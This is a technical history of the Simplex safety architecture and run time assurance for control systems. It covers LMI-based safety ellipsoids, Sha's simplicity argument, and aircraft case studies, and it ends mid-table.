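Bak and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no prediction during operation. Engineers consider every command the actuators could carry out, calculate how far the state could move in one sampling period, and set the switching border that far inside the safety region. For the cart, the complex controller could then run only while V was below about 0.217, a region with less than half the area of the original ellipse. With a sampling period of 10 milliseconds, the buffer between the two borders is much thinner, and the complex controller can run in about 94 percent of the original area.

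The sampling period also affects the safety controller. The proof that V falls applies to a controller that adjusts its command continuously, but a computer holds each command until the next sample. V still falls from one sample to the next at every state in the region when the period is 0.1 seconds, but with a period longer than one second the safety controller makes the cart unstable, as a long period did with the cruise control. Engineers therefore have to check the safety controller at the sampling rate it will use.

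### Finding the largest ellipsoid

The ellipse in this example came from one convenient choice of P. Other choices satisfy the same limits and leave the complex controller more room. Engineers can search for the largest ellipsoid by writing the requirements as linear matrix inequalities (LMIs). An LMI requires a matrix M, whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns, to be positive definite, meaning that xᵀMx is positive for every nonzero x. Negative definite means that xᵀMx is negative for every nonzero x, and the semidefinite versions of both conditions also allow it to be zero.

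Let the region be all states with xᵀPx at most 1. The unknowns are Q, the inverse of P, and Y, which stands for KQ. The ellipsoid's volume grows with the determinant of Q, so the computer maximises the logarithm of that determinant subject to four constraints:

1. Q must be positive definite, so that the region is a proper ellipsoid.
2. AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ must be negative definite. V then falls at every state except the target while the safety controller is driving.
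3. For each limit on the state, written as |aᵀx| ≤ 1, the number aᵀQa must be at most 1. This keeps the whole ellipsoid within the limit. For the cart's track, it says that the ellipse may extend at most 1 metre from the centre.
4. For each actuator with limit m, the matrix with m² and Yⱼ in its first row and Yⱼᵀ and Q in its second must be positive semidefinite, where Yⱼ is the row of Y for that actuator. The safety controller then never asks for more than m anywhere in the ellipsoid.

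Engineers recover the gains from K = YQ⁻¹. Substituting Y makes the method practical. The second constraint contains a product of two unknowns when written in terms of P and K, which makes the search much harder. Rewriting it in terms of Q and Y makes it linear and the whole problem convex, so any local optimum a solver finds is also a global optimum.

If the cart keeps its existing safety controller, the best ellipse is 1.25x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² ≤ 1. It reaches the limits of both the track and the motor and has 59 percent more area than the first ellipse. The disputed command's predicted state, with a position of 0.44 and a velocity of 0.5, gives 0.712 in the new formula. This is below the limit of 1, so the decision module could now accept the command. The improved proof makes this possible without any change to the cart or the safety controller.

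The solver can also choose the gains, but the controller that gives the largest region may not be useful. For example, u = −2x₁ acts like a spring without friction. It keeps the cart within both limits from anywhere in the ellipse x₁² + 0.5x₂² ≤ 1, which is another 41 percent larger, but the cart would swing back and forth forever. The second constraint rules out this exact controller because V has to fall, but it allows controllers arbitrarily close to it that take an extremely long time to settle.

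Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, address this by requiring V to fall by at least a fixed fraction in every sampling period. They derive the fraction from a recovery deadline. For example, for √V to shrink to 2 percent of its initial value within 100 periods, V has to fall by about 7.5 percent per period. Adhikary and Dey write that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no such deadline, but Spångéus and Karström (1999), in *An LMI based method for safety controller design*, had already required their controller to push the state a safe distance from the forbidden region within a prescribed time.

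### The pendulum report and the vapour deposition system

Bak and colleagues credit the LMI method for Simplex to an SEI report that Seto and Sha published in 1999, *A case study on analytical analysis of the inverted pendulum real-time control system*. The method takes the linear model and the constraints and produces the gain matrix K and the matrix P, which defines the ellipsoid. The report thus provided a calculated switching boundary for the pendulum that the SEI had been showing to visitors since 1993.

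*Model Predictive Real-Time Monitoring of Linear Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) describes the approach of Seto and his co-authors as running the complex controller while the state is well within the ellipsoid and switching to the safety controller when the state is about to leave it. The paper adds that the original method allowed for actuator limits but not for disturbances.

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) had also taken Simplex beyond laboratory experiments. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* demonstrated it for plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in making computer chips. An electric field turns low-pressure gases in a chamber into a plasma, and reactive fragments from the plasma form a thin film on a silicon wafer.

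The deposition process is much closer than the pendulum to the example in the 1995 report of a factory that turned down a better production process. A deposition controller that performs badly may make the wafers useless, and a manufacturer that halts the equipment to test a new program loses output. Seto and colleagues presented Simplex as a way to introduce improvements while the system was running. The case is evidence that Simplex could be applied to an industrial process, but weaker evidence that factory engineers would find it easy to apply, because the architecture's developers chose the case themselves.

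Sha, who had moved to the University of Illinois, presented *Dependable system upgrade* (Sha, 1998) at a real-time systems conference in Madrid that December. Sha argued more broadly that, for at least twenty years, engineers had been inventing technologies much faster than industry adopted them. In Sha's view, research had concentrated on what new installations could do, and more of it should aim to reduce the risk and cost of changing systems that already worked. Sha proposed using analytically redundant controllers to do this. The calculated safety region made the proposal more concrete by letting engineers compute whether an upgrade's commands kept the plant recoverable.

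### What the ellipsoid leaves out

The decision module's refusal in the cart example was a false alarm, because the first ellipse excluded a state from which the cart could recover. At a position of 0.44 metres and a velocity of 0.5 metres per second, full braking would stop the cart within about 6 centimetres. Even the gentler safety controller would turn it back at 0.55 metres without commanding an acceleration of more than 1.44 metres per second squared.

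The cart is simple enough to show how much an ellipse can miss. A state is recoverable if full braking can stop the cart before it reaches the end of the track, and the area of all such states is easy to calculate:

| States in which the complex controller may run | Area | Share of recoverable states |
|---|---|---|
| All recoverable states | 7.54 | 100% |
| Largest ellipse for the given safety controller | 3.14 | 42% |
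| First ellipse, V ≤ 4/9 | 1.97 | 26% |
| First ellipse with a buffer for a 0.1-second period | 0.96 | 13% |

Bak and colleagues identify two causes. First, the method keeps the safety controller within the actuator limits at all times. A controller that briefly commands more than the motor can deliver may still recover the plant, but the proof does not cover that case, so the ellipsoid excludes the states where it occurs.

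The second cause is the ellipsoid's shape. Engineers usually set a separate limit for each variable, which describes a box, and an ellipsoid cannot fill a box's corners. The unfilled share grows quickly with the number of variables. A circle covers 79 percent of the smallest square that contains it, but a ball fills only 31 percent of its box in four dimensions and about 0.25 percent in ten. Some corners are unsafe anyway, since a cart near the end of the track and moving fast towards it cannot stop in time, but the ellipsoid also excludes corners that are safe.

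Bak and colleagues measured how much this mattered for a pendulum with four state variables and a limited motor. They divided the state space into a grid and counted the points where each rule let the complex controller run. In their simulations, a perfect rule would have enlarged the ellipsoid's region by 247 percent, so the ellipsoid covered less than a third of the usable states. Calculating reachable states while the plant was running enlarged the region by 227 percent.

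These losses reduce performance rather than safety. They can still undermine the architecture in practice, because engineers who repeatedly see the safety controller take over unnecessarily have little incentive to install a better complex controller.

### Disturbances, damage and measurement errors

The opposite kind of error is more dangerous. The proof that the state stays in the ellipsoid holds only for the plant in the equations, and a real cart also encounters friction, slopes and wind. If an outside force adds an acceleration w, V changes at the rate −(x₁² + x₂²) + (x₁ + x₂)w, and the second term can be positive. For the first ellipse, V still falls everywhere on the border as long as w stays below about 0.37 metres per second squared, nearly a fifth of what the motor can produce. A disturbance of 0.5 can push the state across the border, so the guarantee no longer holds.

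Engineers can account for the disturbance in the design if they know its maximum size. Spångéus and Karström did this within a year of the 1998 papers by designing a safety controller that worked despite disturbances and with a bounded command. They acknowledged that using LMIs made their results somewhat conservative. Their method also applied only to plants in which the command directly affects the rate of change of a particular output. A motor that sets the cart's acceleration directly affects how fast its velocity changes, but only indirectly affects how fast its position changes, so the method in this form would not cover the cart's track limit.

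Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad (2025), in *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems*, solve a single linear matrix inequality (LMI) problem to find both the feedback law and an ellipsoid that the state cannot leave under any disturbance up to a given size. Designing for larger disturbances restricts the complex controller more. If the actual disturbances exceed the assumed maximum, the guarantee no longer holds.

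The model can also be wrong about the plant. A pendulum is nonlinear, but the usual linear model replaces the sine of the rod's angle with the angle, which is about 4 percent too large at 29 degrees and 19 percent too large at 57 degrees. The ellipsoid is therefore reliable only near the upright position, unless engineers treat the error as another disturbance.

Damage can invalidate a model that was accurate when engineers built the system. If a worn motor gave the cart only half the commanded acceleration, V would rise under the safety controller at the position of 0.4 and velocity of 0.3 from the earlier example. The cart would still come to rest eventually, but the first ellipse would no longer confine it on the way. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha made the general point in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the plant moves, and a safety controller designed for the intact plant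 may not work for the damaged one. They proposed a modified Simplex architecture to handle physical and software failures at the same time. In the original architecture, a broken motor is a more serious threat than any bug in the complex controller because it also weakens the safety controller.

Shen and Wang studied cases where the limits change rather than the plant. For example, a new obstacle on the track could make some states in the old ellipsoid unsafe. Redesigning the safety controller during operation is usually too slow, so Shen and Wang keep its gains and move its target. This moves and resizes the ellipsoid, and the computer searches for a target that keeps the entire ellipsoid within the new limits. In their simulations, this search was 100 to 10,000 times faster than a redesign. With a deadline of 1.5 seconds, it succeeded in 49 percent of cases, while redesign never succeeded.

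Even with a perfect model, the safety check depends on accurate measurements of the current state. If the sensors report a position of 0.4 and a velocity of 0.3, V appears to be 0.405 and the cart seems safe. But if the true velocity is 0.4, V is 0.48 and the cart has already left the region. The SEI's team had met this problem with the ball and beam, where noisy velocity readings disrupted the decision logic. Engineers can move the switching border inwards to allow for the largest possible error, much as they do for the sampling period.

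A fixed margin only works if the error has a maximum. Adhikary and Dey model the noise as Gaussian (a bell curve) and filter it with an observer. A Gaussian error can in principle be any size, so the margin makes an undetected escape unlikely but not impossible.

Delay has a similar effect, because an old reading describes where the cart used to be. If every reading is one period old, the decision module can compensate by predicting two periods ahead, using the command already in force for the first period. Unpredictable delays, which matter most when sensors, computers and motors share a communication network, require a margin for the worst case. *NetSimplex* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2013) adapted the architecture to such networks and kept linear feedback for the safety controller.

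### Handover and repeated switching

The SEI's four-stage procedure for replacing a controller included a waiting period for the new controller's output to settle. A safety controller has no time to wait. With the form u = Kx, it can issue a correct command in the first period after takeover, because the command depends only on the current state and not on a running total of past errors. If the system estimates velocity with an observer, though, the observer has to run all the time, or the first few commands will use a poor estimate.

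The command may still jump. In the cart example, it changes from the complex controller's last value to −1, perhaps swinging from hard acceleration to braking. The ellipsoid guarantees that the cart stays within its limits after such a jump, but not that the ride is smooth or that the gears last. Pordal and colleagues reduce the jolt by blending the two controllers' commands, with the backup controller's share depending on how close the state is to the edge of the ellipsoid.

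Returning control to the complex controller can cause more trouble than taking it away, because the two controllers may start to alternate rapidly, which control engineers call chattering. Suppose the complex controller has a bug that always pushes the cart outwards. The safety controller takes over at the border and brings the state slightly inside. If the decision module then hands control straight back, the state returns to the border within a few periods and the cycle repeats. Chattering wears out the equipment and keeps the cart from doing its task, but it does not break the safety guarantee, because the decision module checks every command.

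The usual remedy is hysteresis, using different thresholds for taking control and giving it back. Spångéus and Karström used it to avoid chattering, and Shen and Wang describe Simplex as returning control only when the state is sufficiently far inside the region. For the cart, the decision module could take over at V = 4/9 and return control once V had fallen to 2/9. The wait would be short, since V halves in at most 1.2 seconds under the safety controller. Hysteresis makes the switching less frequent but does not end it, and a complex controller with a permanent fault would drive the cart back to the border each time.

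Switching among several safety controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. For example, two controllers might act on the cart like a soft spring and a stiff spring, each with a little friction. Either one alone would bring the cart to rest. But if the soft spring is active whenever the cart moves outwards and the stiff one whenever it moves back, the cart travels farther out and returns faster on every swing. The proof for a single ellipsoid does not rule this out, because each controller may have its own Lyapunov function V, and a switch that lowers one controller's V may raise the other's.

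Adhikary and Dey use several backup controllers with different sampling periods, because a slower controller leaves more processor time for other programs but reacts less quickly. Changing the period can cause an unstable transient even when the gains are right for both the old and new periods. They therefore analyse the controllers' Lyapunov functions together and allow changes only between periods for which the combined system still recovers at the required rate.

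## 2001: the argument for using simplicity to control complexity

By 2000 engineers could calculate when a safety controller had to take over, but Simplex was still mainly a way of upgrading control software. In the IEEE Software article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) presented Simplex as one case of a general principle for building reliable systems.

The article questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, describes two camps. One wants several different programs, by analogy with a mixed crop that resists disease. The other wants to devote all resources to getting a single version right. Sha thought the degree of diversity mattered less than having a simple, reliable core that could perform the critical functions alone.

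### Complexity, effort and reliability

Sha began with three postulates. Complex software is harder to make reliable than simple software. Programmers fix the obvious bugs quickly, but the last few are much harder to find. And every budget is finite, so a team that writes three versions can put only a third of its effort into each.

Complexity here means logical complexity, the number of steps it takes to verify a program. It grows with the number of cases or states a tester has to cover and has little to do with how long the program takes to run. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, is slow but easy to verify, so it counts as simple.

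Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary with the same title as the article, sets out the reliability model. A program with failure rate λ has probability exp(−λt) of running for a time t without failing. Sha made λ proportional to the complexity C and inversely proportional to the development effort E, which gives

R = exp(−kCt/E),

where k is a constant. With k and t set to 1, a program with C = 1 and E = 10 has a reliability of exp(−0.1), or 0.905. If three teams share the same effort, each version has a reliability of only exp(−0.3), or 0.741. A majority vote succeeds when at least two versions work, which has probability 3(0.741)² − 2(0.741)³, or 0.833. Writing three versions has raised the chance of failure from 9.5 to 16.7 percent. This calculation even favours voting, because it assumes that the versions fail independently.

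Now suppose the team spends half its effort on a core with a tenth of the complexity. With C = 0.1 and E = 5, the core's reliability is exp(−0.02), or 0.980. The other half goes to the complex program, whose reliability falls to 0.819. Splitting the effort this way makes the critical service more dependable and the full service less dependable, which is worthwhile only if users can tolerate losing the full service occasionally.

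Mission length matters too. An exercise in a later version of the University of Illinois slides considers a component with a mean time to failure of ten years. After 15 years, a single component has a 22 percent chance of still working. Three voting components do worse, at 13 percent, even if each receives the full budget, because by then most of them have probably failed. A single component with a backup a tenth as complex, developed with the same effort, has an 89 percent chance of providing at least the basic service. That figure assumes the two fail independently and the switch between them always works.

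### What depends on the formula

Foo's summary says that a single version beats three nearly all the time. The formula supports this only for modest budgets:

| Arrangement | Reliability, total effort 10 | Reliability, total effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One complex program | 0.905 | 0.9900 |
| Three versions with majority voting | 0.833 | 0.9974 |
| Simple core alone, with half the effort | 0.980 | 0.9980 |
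| Recovery block with three full-complexity programs | 0.983 | 0.99997 |
| Complex program with the simple core as fallback | 0.996 | 0.99996 |

With C = 1, voting is more reliable than the single version once the total effort exceeds about 22. Developers of critical software are the most likely to spend that much, so for them the argument against N-version programming has to depend on shared faults. Sha also made that argument, pointing out that no method can guarantee independent faults or reliably measure the effect of correlated ones. The last two rows assume both independent faults and a perfect test for failures, and at the larger budget the simple fallback is no longer more reliable than three full programs.

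The core's advantage over the single program doesn't follow from the postulates alone either. If the failure rate fell with the fourth power of effort, halving the effort would multiply the rate by 16, and a tenfold cut in complexity would not make up for it. The formula also has the awkward property that the same code can have different failure rates depending on how it is divided. If the program with C = 1 and E = 10 is counted as two halves, each with C = 0.5 and E = 5, its total failure rate doubles.

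The model also leaves out luck. In the model, equal effort on equally complex programs always produces equal reliability, but six of Knight and Leveson's 27 student programs never failed, while others written from the same specification did. *Software Diversity as a Measure for Reducing Development Risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) treats diversity as a hedge against this uncertainty at the start of a project. *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components* (Strigini, 2007) states that all the empirical evidence shows some gain from diversity. Both are reasons to doubt that one version is generally best, but neither is an argument against a simple core, because the core is a different program from the one it backs up.

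The stronger argument for the core does not depend on failure rates. Engineers can sometimes prove a small program correct when proving a large one is infeasible, and the critical service then depends on that proof. Sha expressed this through residual complexity, the part that still needs checking. A formally verified program that engineers can reuse unchanged has none, so the formula gives it a reliability of 1 regardless of effort. This holds only if the program is suitable for its new use without changes, and the reuse of Ariane 4 software on Ariane 5 had shown that engineers can wrongly assume it is.

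### From sorting to control

Sha illustrated the principle with sorting, where the critical requirement is to put the items in the right order and speed is only desirable. Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort but cannot verify quicksort, which is faster and more complicated. They can sort the items with quicksort and pass the output to bubble sort, which confirms in one pass that the list is in order or sorts it if it isn't.

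The Illinois slides illustrate this with an exam question. Joe remembers bubble sort but has only a 50 percent chance of writing quicksort correctly. A fast, correct program earns an A, a slow, correct one a B, and an incorrect one an F. With quicksort alone, Joe has even odds of an A or an F. If he adds bubble sort as a guard, he gets a B instead of an F when his quicksort is wrong.

Lee Pike, in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), noticed that bubble sort orders whatever list it receives, so it will not detect that quicksort has lost or changed an item. Sha's 2008 position paper had already solved this problem with a verified object called "permute". Quicksort can access the list only through this object, which lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. The object then checks the order, and a timer detects when quicksort runs too long. If the result is late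 or wrong, bubble sort takes over. The guarantee holds for any sorter, including a person sorting by hand.

Pike also asked whether runtime monitoring assumes independent failures, as N-version programming does. It does if engineers have tested the monitor but not proved it correct, because the monitor and the program might then fail on the same input. A proof that the monitor is correct removes the need for that assumption.

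A correct program may still be too slow. Bubble sort can need up to 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items, which would take more than eight minutes at a billion comparisons per second. A fast sorting method takes about a fiftieth of a second. A system that needs the sorted list within a second will therefore fail if it uses bubble sort, even though the result would eventually be correct. Sha's remedy was to replace bubble sort with a faster program that engineers had also verified.

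The position paper lists three properties that engineers have to verify for any such arrangement, given a stated set of faults:

- **Protection:** faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the software that connects the two.
- **Timeliness:** the simple component always runs within its time limits.
- **Fault tolerance:** the simple component works correctly despite every fault in the stated set.

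In the sorting system, separate virtual machines keep the programs apart, and the timer limits how long bubble sort waits. The fault-tolerance condition is the hardest to define because it covers only the faults someone thought to include.

A program can check a sorted list before anyone uses it, so a wrong answer causes only a delay. Motor commands have no comparable test. In Sha's design, the decision module checks only whether the plant would still be recoverable after a command, and accepts the command if it would.

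Sha called this forward recovery. The safety controller starts from the plant's current state, whereas a recovery block goes back to saved values. Feedback control already works this way and can correct the effects of a bad command much as it corrects those of a gust of wind. One analogy in Foo's summary is democracy, which depends more on being able to remove bad leaders than on finding infallible ones. According to the summary, software engineers seldom used forward recovery because they thought it too difficult. Linear matrix inequalities had made it systematic for plants that engineers can approximate with linear equations, one operating range at a time.

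The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. The guarded sorter always delivers a correct list, but a guarded controller can be safe and still useless. For example, a program that parks the cart in the middle of its track will never trigger the safety controller, so catching it takes a separate check on performance. Telelab, a web-based laboratory that Sha's group built at Illinois, had such a check. Users could submit their own software for a real pendulum, even if it had bugs, and watch the result on video. The system took back control when it detected that performance was getting worse.

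### The Boeing 777

Sha's main industrial example was the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995 as Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers translate the pilot's movements into electrical commands for the control surfaces. Sha described the 777 as having two controllers. The normal one is sophisticated and performs well over a wide range of conditions. The secondary one is based on control laws, the rules for calculating commands, that Boeing developed for the 747 and had used for more than 25 years. Sha wrote that the 777 under its normal controller should stay within the states that the secondary controller can stabilise, which would make its design similar to that of the SEI's pendulum.

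Accounts by Boeing engineers support part of this. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in the computers, electrical power, hydraulics and communication paths. Each of the three flight computers has three processing lanes. According to Foo's summary, the lanes use different makes of processor, but Bartley (2001) writes in *Boeing B-777* that they all compute the same control laws. Boeing considered writing dissimilar programs for the lanes but settled on one, partly because managing three separate teams looked very difficult. That decision fits Sha's doubts about dividing effort.

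The match with Simplex is much looser. Bartley describes three modes:

| Mode | What calculates the commands | When the aircraft uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Flight computers, with all functions | Routine flight |
| Secondary | The same flight computers, with reduced functions | After failures such as the loss of all air data |
| Direct | Simpler electronics that take commands straight from the pilot's controls | If all three flight computers or their data links fail, or if the pilot selects it |

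The 777 switches to Secondary mode when equipment fails. Bartley does not describe a monitor that switches control when the aircraft is about to leave the region from which the secondary laws could recover it. Bartley also does not trace those laws to the 747, although the chapter compares the two aircraft's cockpit controls. Sha may have been right about where the laws came from, but the 777 is not evidence that a Simplex decision module had worked on an airliner.

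Direct mode is arguably the better example of a simple fallback, because it bypasses the flight computers. The pilot can select it with an overhead switch, so its decision module is partly human. Boeing also gave the pilot final authority in Normal mode. If the pilot banks too steeply, the control wheel becomes harder to turn, but the pilot can overpower it. In Simplex, the complex controller cannot override the decision module.

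### Whether the core exists and stays simple

Sha served on a National Academy committee on dependable software from 2005 to 2007. Sha's CV, the University of Illinois' *College of Engineering Biographical Data* (2020), describes the principle of using simplicity to control complexity as a key component of the committee's report. But Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, said developers had found Simplex hard to use because it was unclear which problems it solved.

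Crenshaw argued that the task must divide into a minimal set of features and a desired set, and that without this division "the Simplex architecture is useless". Power steering divides easily because the driver must always be able to steer, which a mechanical linkage can ensure, while the motor only makes steering easier. Sha's position paper gives the example of an infusion pump that lets a patient request painkillers after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump can be safe if something simple limits the dose.

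Other tasks have no simple fallback. A factory machine can often stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, and landing in bad weather may require most of what the complex controller can do. If the minimum safe service is nearly as hard to provide as full service, the safety controller will be nearly as complex as the program it protects against.

The decision module can grow as well. For the pendulum, it simply compares the state with a boundary that engineers calculated in advance. Crenshaw pointed out that this requires a sufficiently accurate estimate of the state, and that a faulty sensor would have defeated the original prototype. Chemical processes can be harder still because, according to Foo's summary, they often lack a precise model, so engineers may have to find the recoverable states by experiment.

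Crenshaw encountered the estimation problem in an Illinois laboratory where a camera tracked small cars, which sometimes collided. In trials, the revised system reported the cars correctly at least 99 percent of the time. It also reported a confidence level for each position, so that other components could stop a car whose location was uncertain. Stopping was a simple and safe response, but knowing when to stop depended on a complex vision system that was far less reliable than aviation requires.

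The safety controller, the decision module and the state estimator all count towards the trusted core. Suppose they form one program that receives half of a total effort of 10. If that program is half as complex as the full controller, its reliability is 0.905, the same as that of the full controller if it had received all the effort. Supporting code accumulates easily. Boeing's engineers estimated that only about a fifth of the 777's flight-control software implemented the control laws, while the rest managed redundancy and ground maintenance.

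### When the requirements are wrong

The formula covers only failures to meet the specification, so it leaves out mistakes in the specification itself. A verified program that sorts patients by name doesn't help a hospital that needs them sorted by urgency. If an infusion pump's limit is right for an adult but the patient is a child, the trusted part of the pump will meet its specification and still permit an overdose.

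A backup does not help if it has the same fault as the primary system. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp recount that Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's motion, with identical hardware and software. The active one shut down after a number grew too large for its software, but the backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason. A simpler program in the backup might have avoided the overflow, but not if its designers had kept the same assumption about the rocket's speed.

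Simplicity gives some indirect protection here. Sha wanted the safety controller's requirements limited to critical functions and essential services. Experts can review a short list of requirements more thoroughly than a long one, but they still have to know what belongs on it. Crenshaw made the same point about faults, writing that Simplex is limited by "developer paranoia" because a system can withstand only the failures its developers anticipate.

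## 1996 to 2014: from F-16 software upgrades to run time assurance

Military aircraft of the 1990s had much the same problem as the factories that had first interested the SEI. The aircraft stayed in service for decades, their software ran on obsolete computers, and every change was expensive to test. Air Force and Lockheed Martin engineers described the difficulties in CrossTalk (2001), a US defence software journal. Earlier programmers had often written timing constants into the code that assumed a particular processor's speed, so a faster computer could break unchanged software. Years of small changes had also eroded the original designs, and the current team might never have met the designers.

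### INSERT and the F-16

In the late 1990s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded Incremental Software Evolution for Real Time Systems (INSERT), a project to apply Simplex to this problem. The partners were Lockheed Martin's aircraft division in Fort Worth, Carnegie Mellon and the Air Force Research Laboratory. *INSERT* (Calloni, DelPrincipe and colleagues, 1999) describes how engineers wrap a reliable baseline algorithm in the SEI's architecture and then add new functions with minimal testing, because the baseline can take over if a new function fails. A team could also build an aircraft's main onboard program from scratch this way and have a dependable interim version at every stage.

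The trial software was the Automated Maneuvering and Attack System, which steers an F-16 through an attack. It was more than a decade old by then. General Dynamics' *AFTI/F-16 Automated Maneuvering Attack System Test Reports/Special Technologies and Outlook* (1986) covers tests of it on an experimental F-16. In *A COTS-based solution for reliable upgrade of legacy systems*, Calloni, DelPrincipe and Littlejohn (2000) converted the algorithm from JOVIAL, an old military programming language, into design diagrams. A commercial tool generated C++ code from the diagrams, and the code ran on an ordinary Intel computer. In a simulator, the code behaved exactly as the original specification required, and the team estimated that the approach could save 80 percent of the original development cost.

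An exact match is good evidence for the translation but barely tests Simplex, which matters when new software behaves differently from the old. The team also did not report a flight. Several of its members did fly converted software on an F-117 stealth fighter, but in a separate project to translate JOVIAL into C. That flight checked that the translated weapon software worked correctly and did not involve a fallback controller.

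Seto worked with Ferreira and Marz, who also co-wrote the 1999 INSERT paper, on landing an F-16 automatically, a flight problem closer to the pendulum. Their SEI case study used linear matrix inequalities to design a baseline controller. The method suits a landing as long as the aircraft stays close to a steady approach, where linear equations describe its motion well. The safety region limits combinations of errors. For example, an aircraft slightly below its intended path may be recoverable at the right speed, but not if it is also slow and sinking.

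### Controllers that learn in flight

INSERT dealt with programs that change only when somebody upgrades them, but an adaptive controller changes during flight. If an aileron jams, a conventional controller keeps using gains its designers chose for an intact aircraft, while an adaptive one can learn to steer with the surfaces that still work.

Regulators and engineers had no established way to approve such a program. Under the aviation standard DO-178B, software in service must behave as it did during verification. In the NASA paper *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues point out that learning software is still deterministic, because it does the same thing whenever it starts from the same values and receives the same inputs. But engineers cannot easily prove that the learning settles on a good answer, does so quickly enough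 and remains stable on the way.

Most learning algorithms repeatedly correct their current estimate by adding a gain times the latest prediction error. Suppose an aircraft's response to a command u is b times u, and the program's estimate of b is T. At each step the program adds to T the product of Ku and the difference between the measured response and the predicted response, Tu. This multiplies the error in T by 1 − Ku². With K at 0.6 and u at 1, the error shrinks by 60 percent per step. With u at 2, the multiplier is −1.4 and the error grows. With u at zero, T does not change. Whether the estimate converges therefore depends on how the pilot is flying.

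Jacklin and colleagues describe a less obvious version of the last case. Once an adaptive controller works well, its commands hardly change, and most of the remaining variation in the measurements is sensor noise. The controller may then start fitting the noise and lose what it has learned. Engineers can turn learning off at times or add small disturbances to the commands, but both remedies are hard to verify. A more complicated controller can also settle on a poor solution because of its starting values, and one that restarts in mid-flight will not start from the values its developers tested. After sudden damage, the controller may have only a few seconds to learn anything useful.

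For predictable changes, such as those in speed and altitude, engineers can calculate several sets of gains in advance and switch between them. Learning is most useful when nobody can predict how the aircraft will behave, which is also when testing beforehand is least informative. *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) describes a similar difficulty with the standards, which work well in conservative fields because they draw on long experience with similar systems.

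### NASA's F-15 neural network flights

NASA put a learning controller on a heavily modified, piloted F-15. Burken and Larson (2009) note in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* that engineers had worked on adaptive control since the early 1950s, but that research on it dwindled after an X-15 rocket plane crashed.

On the F-15, a conventional controller ran on four redundant computers with Level A software. The neural network ran on one separate computer with Level B software and could only add corrections to the roll, pitch and yaw commands. To give the network something to correct, the team simulated a jammed control surface and changed how the canards (the small surfaces ahead of the wings) responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow.

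The team first tried to prove with Lyapunov methods that the adaptive system was stable, but the result was inconclusive. They then assumed that the network's output could jump to an extreme value at any moment, and tried to ensure the aircraft could survive such a jump. They required that no jolt exceed 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways, and that no manoeuvre load the structure beyond 80 percent of its limit.

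The main protection, which the team called a floating limiter, placed a window around the network's current correction. Inside the window, the correction could change rapidly. If it reached the edge, the limiter held it there and let the window move only at a fixed, slower rate. The limiter also signalled the network to stop learning, and a counter measured how long the correction stayed at the edge. If the counter reached its maximum, or the correction hit an outer limit, the system disengaged the network and faded back to the conventional controller over one second.

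A second monitor used a model to estimate the loads at 40 places in the airframe and disengaged the network if any load exceeded its design limit. Both monitors ran 80 times a second on the redundant flight computers, so a fault in the network's computer could not disable them.

The floating limiter disengaged the network 14 times, which shows that the protection worked in flight. Burken and Larson do not say whether any of these events would have become dangerous, so the count does not show how often the aircraft needed the protection. The limiter checked the network's output, whereas a Simplex decision module would check whether the aircraft could still recover. Checking the output was reasonable for a small correction, because engineers can work out the worst effect of a bounded signal without knowing whether the signal is right. But a badly damaged aircraft may need a large and sudden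 correction, which the limiter cannot distinguish from a fault.

### From safety wrappers to run time assurance

The term "run time assurance" comes from work that Lockheed Martin did with Barron Associates, a small research company in Charlottesville, Virginia. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) credits the two companies with the original concept and traces interest in it to 2002. A contract notice in SAM Daily, *Validation and Verification of Intelligent and Adaptive Control Systems* (2002), reports that the Air Force awarded Lockheed Martin $999,957 that August for a project of the same name.

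The phrase "run time assurance" may have caught on later. In 2005, David Ward of Barron Associates presented the company's work to a committee of aerospace control engineers. His presentation, *Current Research* (Ward, 2005), listed "Run-Time V&V (with Lockheed)", where V&V stands for verification and validation. *Selected Current Research* (Ward, 2007) still used that term and called the protective software a safety wrapper.

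The SEI's original Simplex had one decision module for each controller. Barron's engineers gave each of several modules in an unmanned aircraft its own wrapper and backup, and put another wrapper around the whole system. A fault then disables only the module concerned. For example, if the program that divides work among the control surfaces fails, the aircraft reverts to a classical fixed assignment but keeps its other advanced functions. If a controller based on an inverted model of the aircraft fails, a classical feedback controller replaces it. Another monitor could keep a controller running but command a slower response from the aircraft.

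One of the wrappers dealt with a fault that a safety region would miss. An aircraft with defective guidance might circle a waypoint forever without reaching it, while still flying safely. The monitor checked for this and, if it found the problem, shut off the complex guidance logic and used a simpler method to return the aircraft to base.

The Air Force project looked more broadly at what it would take to certify the next generation of flight controllers. Tallant, Bose and colleagues presented its plan and preliminary results in *Validation & Verification of Intelligent and Adaptive Control Systems* (2005). They expected that advanced controllers would reach service only if they could be verified affordably.

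Storm (2009), in *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems*, a Lockheed Martin presentation, gives the project's cost estimates for aircraft with these emerging control systems:

| Increase over a conventional control system | Single aircraft | Several aircraft working together |
|---|---|---|
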